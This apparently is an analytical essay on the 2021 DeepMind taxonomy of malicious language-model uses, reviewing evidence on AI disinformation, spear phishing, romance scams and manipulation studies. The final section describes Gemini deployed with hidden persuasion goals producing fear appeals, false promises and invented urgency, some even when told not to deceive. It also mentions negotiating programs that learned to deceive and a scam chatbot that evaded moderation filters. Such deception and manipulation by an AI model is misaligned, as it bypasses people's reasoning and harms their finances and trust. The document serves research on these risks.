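# Laura Weidinger's taxonomy of malicious uses of language models

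## What the 2021 report counts as malicious use, and how it judged the added danger

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. By doing this repeatedly, it can produce answers, essays and working computer code. In December 2021, when the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a long survey of the harm that such programs might do. The survey sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. The malicious uses area has four entries: disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks and weapons;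 and surveillance and censorship.

People usually cite the taxonomy under the name of its lead author, Laura Weidinger, but 23 researchers wrote it, all affiliated with DeepMind and three also with a university. They started in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT gave the general public access to a language model. When they wrote it, only a few research groups and software developers had direct access to a large model.

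The list came from workshops and discussions among DeepMind's own researchers, as Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues explained in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), a shortened version of the report for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They then filled the gaps with a literature review covering computer science, political science, gender studies and other fields, as well as policy papers and newspaper articles. This is a sensible way to collect possibilities, but it doesn't show how often they occur, and people who investigate fraud or track propaganda for a living might have ranked them differently.

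### Intent as the dividing line

Each of the six areas has its own mechanism of harm. Prejudiced output comes largely from prejudice in the training text, and false output arises partly because a likely sentence is not always true. Harm from malicious uses arises "from humans intentionally using the LM [language model] to cause harm". Those people may be ordinary users or developers who build harmful products.

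A model can therefore do harm in malicious use without malfunctioning. A text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, is harmful when a censor uses it because it sorts accurately. Weidinger and colleagues asked whether certain surveillance tools that do harm when they work well should be built at all.

Intent also separates malicious uses from neighbouring risk areas. If a model tells a tourist that the British drive on the right, the error falls under misinformation because nobody meant to mislead. If a user asks for a news story about crimes a politician never committed, the story is disinformation, meaning false information created to mislead, and it belongs to malicious uses. The two texts may look equally plausible and can be told apart only by knowing what the user wanted.

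Harms from human-computer interaction differ from malicious use because they can occur without anyone intending them. A chatbot may steer a trusting user into giving up private information although nobody set out to hurt that user. Weidinger's team pointed to a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which two programs negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive by pursuing their goals, though nobody had planned to do harm.

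The 2021 report discusses a little deliberate misuse outside its category for malicious uses. Under information hazards, the area for true but dangerous information, it also discusses "malicious users", including one who asks which members of parliament would be open to a bribe.

### "Anticipated" and "observed"

The 2021 report labels every risk as either "observed" or "anticipated". An observed risk is already well documented, while an anticipated risk still needs analysis to establish how likely it is and in what circumstances it matters. The report labels all four malicious uses as anticipated and all three misinformation risks as observed. The 2022 conference version changed one of these labels.

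| Entry | Label in 2021 | Label in 2022 | Help expected from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Anticipated | Observed | Lower cost, perhaps greater effect |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Anticipated | Greater effect, less human labour |
| Code for cyberattacks and weapons | Anticipated | Anticipated, with "weapons" gone from the name | Less human labour, lower cost |
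| Surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated | Less human labour, lower cost |

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues reclassified disinformation as an "observed" risk, which they defined as one with evidence in language models already. They had cited most of that evidence the year before, in the form of demonstrations that a model could write fake news that readers took for human work. Neither the 2021 report nor the 2022 paper documents a real disinformation campaign run with a large language model, so "observed" here refers only to what a model can produce.

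The definition of "anticipated" also changed. In 2021 it left the likelihood of a risk open, but by 2022 it meant a risk likely enough to deserve attention. The 2021 entry on weapons, which the 2022 version dropped, referred to software for autonomous weapon systems. It did not mention biological or chemical weapons, which many readers now associate with AI misuse.

### Added danger, in words and in numbers

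Criminals, propagandists and censors all managed without language models, so the four entries should be judged by marginal uplift, meaning what a model adds to a wrongdoer's reach, success or savings beyond the tools and labour available without it. A swindler who can already send a million emails for next to nothing gains little from cheaper sending, but gains a good deal from a program that can keep up the correspondence with everyone who replies.

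Weidinger and colleagues reasoned this way without using the term. They reported a disagreement over whether hired writers would remain cheaper than models for producing disinformation, and noted that mass email already costs little and that mass surveillance once took millions of human analysts. But they did not estimate how much cheaper or more effective any of these activities would become, and their verbs are mostly "may" and "could". They also warned that language models "alone may be insufficient" for such harms, since a wrongdoer might need a purpose-built system around the model.

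What would a proper estimate take? Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out a procedure for open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and run. They wanted to know how much risk these add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search, and they broke the question into six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would carry it out, with what resources, and how.
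2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of extra risk on top of that baseline.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step is easy to forget. For example, an email filter may catch a phishing email whether a human or a machine wrote it.

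The 2021 entries only partly meet this standard. Each names a threat and describes how a model might contribute to it, and most mention what wrongdoers could already do. But they are vague about the attacker's resources, hardly discuss existing defences, and give no evidence of added harm. Such gaps were not unique to DeepMind. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be sound, but does not by itself demonstrate added risk.

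In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tried out their risk framework on two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second judgment holds only as long as better models do not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders, which they assumed would be the case.

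Evidence about the four entries can thus pass three different tests:

- **Capability:** a model can do the job.
- **Use:** someone has done it with a model.
- **Added harm:** the use caused more harm than would have occurred anyway.

Passing one test does not imply passing the next. The fake-news demonstrations of 2021, for example, pass only the capability test. The added-harm test is the hardest because it requires a comparison, such as between people who plan an attack with a model and people who have only the internet. Kapoor's team cited two studies that compared language models with the internet as sources of information for biological attacks. Neither study found that the models, which dated from early 2024 or before, gave a significant advantage.

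Weidinger moved towards the same view. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued that capability tests are necessary but cannot show on their own whether harm will follow, because that depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and in what surroundings. To assess malicious use, they suggested measuring how hard it is for someone to turn a dangerous capability to harmful ends. They also collected the safety evaluations they knew of by October 2023, and most were tests of capability alone, the easiest of the three kinds.

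### What the scope left out

The 2021 report covers only text, leaving out models that combine language with images or robotics. It also excludes dangers that would depend on capabilities several years away, and calls the result a snapshot. It applies the restriction to text strictly but the time limit somewhat loosely, since its entry on code considers future tools that would write programs with less and less human help.

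*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much misuse that restriction left out. The study was led from Google DeepMind, and its team included two of the 2021 report's authors. They collected 191 cases that media sources reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and recorded the tactics in each case and the medium each tactic relied on, which gave 258 pairings. Images account for 86 of these, text for 78, audio for 51 and video for 43, so about seven in ten pairings lie outside text.

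The gap is widest for impersonation. Of its 56 pairings, 49 involve audio or video and only three involve text. The 2021 report had predicted that impersonators would imitate a victim's way of writing. Sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults accounts for another 34 pairings, nearly all of them visual, and has no counterpart among the four entries. Text is the most common medium for the activities that the 2021 report stressed, with 24 of the 44 pairings for mass production and amplification of content and five of the seven for messages tailored to a target.

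Marchal and colleagues also sorted the tactics by goal. Manipulating opinion accounts for about 27% of the 249 counts and scams and fraud for 18%, so two of the taxonomy's four entries describe a large share of what the press was reporting. Cyberattacks account for three counts, or about 1%, and surveillance and censorship do not appear among the goals.

Those last figures, including the 1%, are better read as a sign of what reaches the news than as rates of misuse. Marchal's team acknowledged that journalists favour sensational cases and cases that the public can see or hear. Criminals who use a model to disguise malicious code have every reason to hide it, and companies that notice may not report it. States that read their citizens' messages do not announce it. The period covered also ended in March 2024, when few models could carry out long tasks on their own.

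The definitions also differ. Marchal's team counted deliberate uses that may cause harm, even if the user intended none, as well as attacks on AI systems themselves. About 15% of the counts come from research demonstrations. Others concern election campaigns that used AI to portray their own candidate favorably without disclosing it. That is deceptive, but it is doubtful that it fits Weidinger's "intentionally using the LM to cause harm".

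Most of the remaining cases show actual malicious use, but few establish whether it added harm. In one case, a finance worker sent $25 million to swindlers who had imitated several colleagues on a video call. Collecting such cases cannot show how much the same swindlers would have taken with forged emails and phone calls.

By 2023, Weidinger and colleagues had widened the taxonomy to cover images, audio and video. Malicious use remained one of six areas, with cheaply made deepfake images now given as the example. They also surveyed public evaluations and found only four of audio output and none of video, although press reports of impersonation mostly involved those two media.

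### Controlling access, and the trouble with open weights

Because the harm begins with a person's intention, Weidinger's teams mainly proposed controlling who uses a model and how. In 2021 they suggested regulation, norms for responsible publication and restrictions on access for people who mean harm. In 2022 they named responsible release and monitoring of use as the key measures. Both work best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can then record users' requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

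Monitoring for malicious use is difficult because the definition depends on the user's intent, which a request may not reveal. Weidinger and colleagues gave the example of a request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist, which could come from a humorist or a swindler. To tell the two apart, the developer needs to know more about the user, and in the 2022 version they conceded that finding out may be impractical or may intrude on privacy.

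Kapoor and colleagues described how developers lose most of this control over open-weight models. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, or see what someone does with a copy on a private computer. That person can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce. In 2023, Meta's first LLaMA model spread well beyond the researchers the company had approved.

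Companies that host open-weight models for others can still watch for abuse, and later defences, such as email filters and social media moderation, do not depend on the developer. Kapoor's team also did not accept that closed models are safe by default, because their safeguards fail too. But the main remedy of 2021 suited a time when only a few laboratories had large models.

### Too broad to use?

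In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) raised the more practical objection that taxonomies like Weidinger's are invaluable for mapping harms "but too broad for individual risk assessments". They distinguished a hazard, a possible source of harm, from a risk, which also takes into account how likely and how bad the harm would be. Bleach in a cupboard is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can reach it. Similarly, a model that states falsehoods may pose a high risk when people ask it about politics and a low one when they ask it for fiction. By this definition, the four malicious uses are hazards, because nobody had estimated how likely they were.

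Derczynski and colleagues proposed a separate card for each risk. Each card would list who might be harmed, the conditions required for that harm, and example prompts and outputs. It would also show where the risk fits in existing taxonomies, so they reprinted Weidinger's categories, including all four malicious uses.

So despite the objection, the taxonomy is still useful for roughly the purpose Weidinger and her colleagues claimed. They called it "merely a starting point" in 2021 and an evolving framework in 2022. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) based their own classification by type of harm on the 2022 version. By March 2026, their classification drew on 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks. They reduced the four malicious uses to three by combining surveillance and disinformation, and restored weapons, this time including chemical, biological and nuclear ones.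 A company about to release a chatbot would still have to work out which of these dangers its product makes likely.

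## Disinformation: cheaper to produce, but is it more effective?

The 2021 entry on disinformation is mainly an argument about cost. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a model writing hundreds of texts and a person picking out the good ones. Picking takes less time than writing, so each usable text costs less, and a propagandist can keep the savings or publish more. This works even if the model often writes badly, as long as sorting through its output costs less than writing the texts by hand.

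Weidinger's team cited one source for and one against the claim that using a language model to produce disinformation would be cheaper than hiring writers. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) thought a model could substantially reduce the work. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It needed little help to write short variations on a theme such as climate change denial, and it did reasonably well at rewriting news stories to suit a slant. They concluded that GPT-3 would not replace everyone in an operation but would let a skilled editor produce far more than before.

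Weidinger's team cited Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues' *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) for the opposite prediction, that hired writers would be cheaper. This overstates the paper, which summarised an October 2020 workshop where researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed GPT-3. One participant suggested that human labour "may still be more cost-effective", while others thought automation would be much cheaper. The participants agreed only that someone should study the economics. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues called it "equally possible" that models would be cheaper, which was reasonable when nobody had yet compared the costs.

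### The break-even point

Suppose a human-written item costs *h*, and generating a draft and having a person review it costs *r*. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the propagandist pays for an average of 1/*p* drafts to get one usable item. Each usable item therefore costs *r*/*p*, so using the model is cheaper than human writing when *p* is greater than *r*/*h*.

If a human-written item costs $5 and a reviewed model draft costs $1, to use illustrative prices, the break-even threshold is 20% usable drafts, because five drafts cost as much as one human-written item. If 80% of drafts are usable, each usable item costs $1.25, a saving of 75%. Even a perfect model can't bring the cost below $1 while a person still reads every draft.

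Musser (2023), one of Buchanan's co-authors, later tried this with real wages in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, using press reports on pay and quotas at Russian propaganda outfits. Staff there earned roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of 44 cents for a short post. Musser assumed that reviewing a draft is two to ten times faster than writing one, a range loosely based on studies of programmers using AI assistants.

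With these inputs, the model becomes cheaper once about 25% of its drafts are usable, close to the 20% in the invented example. At 75% usable, the cost of writing falls by about two thirds, which saves over $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts. Campaigns of that size exist. Musser estimated from Twitter's disclosures that accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million tweets in total by the end of 2021, as had accounts linked to Saudi Arabia.

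The workshop participants who were optimistic about automation were probably right about cost. But $3 million is a small sum for a government, and Musser pointed out that running many fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Even in 2023, the model cost at most a couple of cents per post, so cheaper AI changes little as long as people review every draft. Removing the reviewers saves more, but then the bad drafts are posted too.

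Musser also tested monitoring by the developer, the remedy that Weidinger's team favoured. If the developer had a 10% chance of catching the propagandist at each output, using the model would no longer be worth the cost. That holds only if the propagandist has no other model to use. If an open-weight model 90% as good were available, the best possible monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

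### Does the text persuade?

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. The articles covered subjects such as American drone strikes and the war in Syria. For each topic, Goldstein's team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three versions.

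A December 2021 survey covered 8,221 American adults. Each respondent rated the main points of six topics, four without reading anything about them and two after reading an article about each.

| What respondents had read | Share agreeing with the main point |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all versions | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out versions that missed the point | 45.6% |
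| GPT-3 with a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 with a better-written prompt, best of three versions | 52.7% |

Only two of the 18 articles from the original prompts missed the intended point, so about 89% were usable by that standard, far above Musser's threshold. Keeping only the best of three drafts would still save money at the illustrative prices, since three drafts cost $3 and a hired writer costs $5. The 52.7% figure is slightly too favorable, though, because the researchers used survey answers to identify the versions that worked best. A propagandist would have to guess or run a survey too.

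The study used GPT-3, which is now obsolete, and current models can certainly write a persuasive 300-word article. The study's design is a more lasting limitation, because the researchers gave respondents the text to read and asked for their opinion immediately afterwards. Real propagandists have to find readers first, and they need the effect to last.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Around 20 September they began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly published some articles with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the piece favoured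 Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site posted 2.4 times as many articles a day, even excluding a slack period just before the change. It also drew on a wider range of sources. To test persuasion, the team picked 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and surveyed 880 American adults. Articles from both periods shifted opinion, with no significant difference in the size of the effect, and readers found the site about equally credible in both cases.

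This is much better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, since real propagandists chose the tool and how to use it. But a before-and-after comparison can't show what the site would have done without AI. Its operators may have gained money or staff at the same time, and Wack and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out such internal changes. The news also changed when Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch. And a survey of this size, using 20 articles on one subject, could miss a modest difference in persuasiveness.

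The comparison also doesn't settle the argument about hired writers, because DC Weekly hadn't been paying any for these articles. It had been copying and pasting them, which costs almost nothing, so the model can hardly have saved much per article. But the model let the operators produce text that a search engine would not trace to its source, with the slant they wanted, even when the original came from an outlet with a different tone.

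Wack's team thought these articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper, which they could do even if hardly anyone read them. The operators planted more than a dozen invented stories among them. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts.

### False majorities

Weidinger's team thought that "arguably the biggest disinformation risk" was the creation of false "majority opinions", where a few operators make it look as though many people hold a view. In their main example, automated submissions overwhelmed the US government's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. They also cited estimates that bots posted about a fifth of all tweets on the 2016 US presidential election and a third of those on the Brexit referendum.

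All of this happened before large language models could write convincing letters to a regulator. It shows that the tactic is real and was already cheap. Identical wording under hundreds of names is one of the main signs of such campaigns, and a model can avoid it by wording every comment differently.

Repeating a claim also tends to make it more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* concerns the possibility that a model could repeat one message across many accounts without the copied wording that would reveal the repetition.

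Networks of this kind now exist. In June 2025 OpenAI exposed an operation, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write short posts and then the comments underneath them, in English, Chinese and Urdu. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network analysis firm Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) later found accounts on X using the same tactic, some to support China and some to oppose it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suspected that a commercial firm was running the accounts for several clients. The accounts got almost no response except from one another.

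A year later, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT for social media content and for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. If models make it cheaper to run the accounts as well as to write the posts, they reduce the expense that Musser's calculation left out.

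### Getting anyone to look

Sceptics argue that production was never what limited disinformation's reach. The internet already held more falsehood than anyone could read. People have limited time and give much of their attention to outlets and accounts they already follow, so ten times as many fake articles may not attract any more readers.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's nine case studies mostly support this. The operations had become faster and larger, but much of their output was poor, with broken text and stiff synthetic presenters, and it reached few people outside the networks pushing it. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and got minimal engagement. French government investigators nevertheless described its visibility as very high, which suggests that assessments of reach depend heavily on the measure used. Counts of likes and comments leave out people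 who read without responding, and views can come from bots.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also looked into GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. According to the documents, GoLaxy had built AI into a system for collecting data, profiling users and tailoring messages to them. Many people had feared roughly this kind of system. But a company's account of its own product is weak evidence, and the two researchers had seen no compelling sign of a real campaign using such a system.

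The sceptics gained more support from the 2024 elections. Meta monitored that year's many national votes for deepfakes and AI-run disinformation, and concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way". But Meta has an interest in that conclusion and could count only what it noticed, and the finding is now two years old.

A reasonable reply is that disinformation can be useful without being popular, as DC Weekly's filler was. A flood of junk can drown out a conversation without persuading anyone in it. And when an attempt costs almost nothing, a propagandist can fail ninety-nine times and keep trying. On this view, we can learn less from a long list of failures than we could have when each campaign needed an office full of staff, and it is more important to watch for the rare success.

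OpenAI's 2026 reports allow a rough test of effectiveness, because the company grades the influence operations it finds on a six-step scale of impact. The lowest step is for activity that stays on one platform, and OpenAI put a network it called "Tech and Tariffs" there. Few operations get past the second step. But in October 2026, OpenAI rated an Iranian campaign at four and a Russian one at five, the first it had considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

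The Russian campaign operated in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators ran a fake think tank with an invented director and spread forged audio clips. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The operators also claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. At least one such event took place. After a Polish news outlet covered it, a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

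The model seems to have contributed rather little to this. The operators did use AI to make forgeries, but according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), these were a minority of the workload. Mostly they had ChatGPT write reports to their bosses, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The think tank also used an old method that still needs people. Much of its published research came from local employees who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

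The Iranian case fits the sceptics' view less well. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and to pitch and polish long articles, nearly 100 of which appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One was Daily Kos, where anyone can post in the community section, but others had editors who had to accept the articles. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write prose that legitimate outlets would publish.

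OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, which fits the sceptics' view that distribution matters most. But the Iranians got their distribution by writing well. The articles still drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI's scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

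## Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to help scammers mainly by writing convincing, personalized messages and keeping up the correspondence when a victim replied, since mass email was already cheap. Most scams in 2021 opened with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim answered. A model that could handle even a few rounds of replies could identify gullible people without human help, so scammers would pay for fewer hours of work.

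The entry also covers impersonation. A swindler could train a model on someone's old messages, then use it to imitate that person's style and ask their relatives or colleagues for money. In 2021 there was little evidence for any of this. The only actual fraud in the entry involved 120 computer-generated research papers, which were fairly easy to spot and which the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew in 2014.

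### Personal text: spear phishing

Ordinary phishing sends the same fraudulent message to many people, while a spear-phishing email is written for one particular recipient. This is slow by hand because someone has to research the target first. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves on four targets and needed about 34 minutes for each. Their automated tool used one model to search the web for information about the target and another to write the email, and it did the same job for roughly four cents.

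They tried the tool on 101 people recruited around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. An ordinary spam email got 12% of its recipients to click a link. An email by human experts and the tool's emails each got 54%, and the tool's emails got 56% when a person checked them.

The model matched the experts, who sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project. Since one message well suited to students and researchers worked as well as individually researched ones, the experiment is weak evidence that personal details matter. Each group also had only about 25 people, so a single click changes a group's rate by four percentage points. Heiding's team argued that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

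Two years later, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training, starting with only their email addresses. Small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware condensed web search results into a profile of each person, chose a suitable fictitious sender and wrote the email.

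| Type of email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalising emails with a model "almost triples" the click rate. This is probably an overestimate. Everyone who got a personal email had some public information online, but about 86% of those who got a generic one had none, and people with and without public information may use email differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, who clicked about 6% of the time. Personal emails raised the click rate by around 70% compared with this group. The generic emails were also about different topics. They were a password notice and a survey, while the personal ones were mostly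 about things like conferences and collaborations, which may have been more tempting to any recipient.

The added danger is still considerable for the price. At three cents an email, writing to all 3,310 people cost about $100 and brought in roughly 140 more clicks than generic emails would have. The human researcher did much better than the models but needed seven minutes per target. At an illustrative wage of $10 an hour, that is almost $5 per click, against about 30 cents for the models. Writing by hand is therefore still the better method for a swindler targeting one particular finance director, but a model is better when a click from anyone in a large organisation is enough.

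The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were small even for their time. Both facts probably made the models seem less effective than they would be in a real attack. The researchers had also arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter, which would have the opposite effect. This may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

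The people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click, at 6.3% against about 12% for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to write vaguer emails when given long profiles, which a better model might not do. Both teams counted clicks but did not measure how many people would have gone on to hand over a password or money.

### Long conversations: romance scams

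The claim about sustained conversation is easiest to test on romance scams, in which a scammer befriends a stranger by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers whom criminal gangs had trafficked into the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, largely by typing from scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract money.

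To test whether a model could build trust, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It added typing errors, split up long messages and waited before replying. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the program more and sent it most of their messages.

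The human partners in the experiment were university recruits with six hours of training, not scammers. They did this as part of their ordinary work, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledged that a real scammer might do better. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool. The volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real victim can stop answering. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending someone your savings. Still, the experiment shows that a 2025 model could keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, which is longer than the few rounds of replies that Weidinger and colleagues had in mind. A few volunteers grew suspicious, but nearly all of them accepted the model's excuses.

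The interviews are better evidence of what criminals do. All 34 insiders whom the team asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had the model polish their drafts and translate them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. The gangs had also begun to automate opening messages, but nobody reported a gang that had automated all of the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

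As of 2025, models were mostly making coerced workers more productive and had not replaced them. The clearest gain was in reach, since a worker who speaks only Chinese can now court a victim in Italian. Gressel and colleagues expected the early stages to be fully automated as prices fall and police raid more compounds. That seems likely, because software needs no housing and cannot escape. But the gangs have invested heavily in their present system, and insiders thought the final stage was too important to leave to a program.

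Moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta did not correctly identify any of the 250 romance-scam dialogues the researchers generated. Meta's tool did catch almost all of a comparison set of tax scams, which contained threats and demands. In the early stages of a romance scam, the messages are only kind, so a filter has nothing to flag.

### What the loss figures can and cannot tell us

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints from victims of internet crime, records 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

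These are the first official American figures of their kind, but they do not show how much of the $893 million would have been lost without AI. The FBI warned that the count may be too low. Many victims cannot tell that a model wrote to them, so they do not mention AI in their complaints. The figure could also be too high as an estimate of added harm, because some of these victims would have lost the same money to a human swindler. For example, an investment scam that uses a model to polish its messages may owe most of its takings to its fake trading website.

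The trend in total losses doesn't show whether chatbots have increased fraud either. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before most people had access to a chatbot, and have grown by between 21% and 33% a year since then. Fraud can grow quickly for other reasons, such as the spread of cryptocurrency, so the slower growth since 2022 doesn't mean that chatbots slowed it down.

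Much of the AI fraud also falls outside the scope of the 2021 report, which covers only text. The FBI described scams that use cloned voices and fake videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The romance-scam gangs also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that they were who they claimed to be. This fits the press reports that Marchal's team collected. The 2021 report was right that impersonation would become easier, but criminals seem to have found it more useful to copy a person's voice or face than their writing style.

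### Practising on a copy of the victim

In the entry's most speculative argument, Weidinger and colleagues suggested that someone could manipulate a particular person by training a model to imitate them, testing different messages on the imitation, and sending the real person whichever one worked best. They worried especially about elections, where campaigns already use microtargeting, which means showing different messages to different groups of voters based on data about them. With simulations, a campaign could test its messages on an imitation of each voter.

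They compared this to a known way of attacking neural networks. An attacker who cannot see inside a network builds a similar one, searches for inputs that fool the copy, and then tries those on the original. This often works because two networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Whether the method would work on people is less clear. A model trained on someone's messages learns how that person writes, which may be a poor guide to what would change their vote. People also change their minds for reasons that appear nowhere in their messages, such as a conversation at dinner.

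The main evidence was the 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues. As Weidinger and colleagues described it, a program simulated how the rest of the conversation might go and used this to choose messages that would draw a desired response. But negotiation is a favourable case, because the program can score each simulated ending by how good the deal is. A campaign to shift someone's views on immigration has no such score.

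### Gemini tries to change people's minds

Weidinger later returned to manipulation as joint last author of a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They defined manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Under this definition, an honest argument from evidence is persuasion but not manipulation.

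Participants stated a view on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. Some then discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side. Others read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards everyone stated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

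The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal and one of two kinds of instructions. The first kind told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The second didn't ask for these cues and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue under the first kind of instruction and 8.8% under the second. The second figure is more troubling in a way, because nobody had asked for manipulation. The researchers used another model to count the cues, though they had compared its ratings with those of humans.

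Gemini was most effective on finance, where talking to it changed more people's minds than reading the cards did and made them more willing to stake their bonus on its advice. On policy, it was also better than the cards at changing views and getting signatures, but it did not significantly increase donations. On health, Gemini was better than the cards at getting people to switch supplements when it was instructed to manipulate them, but worse at strengthening an existing preference when it was not. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. The cards, which were made to look like reviews by other users, were also unusually persuasive on this topic.

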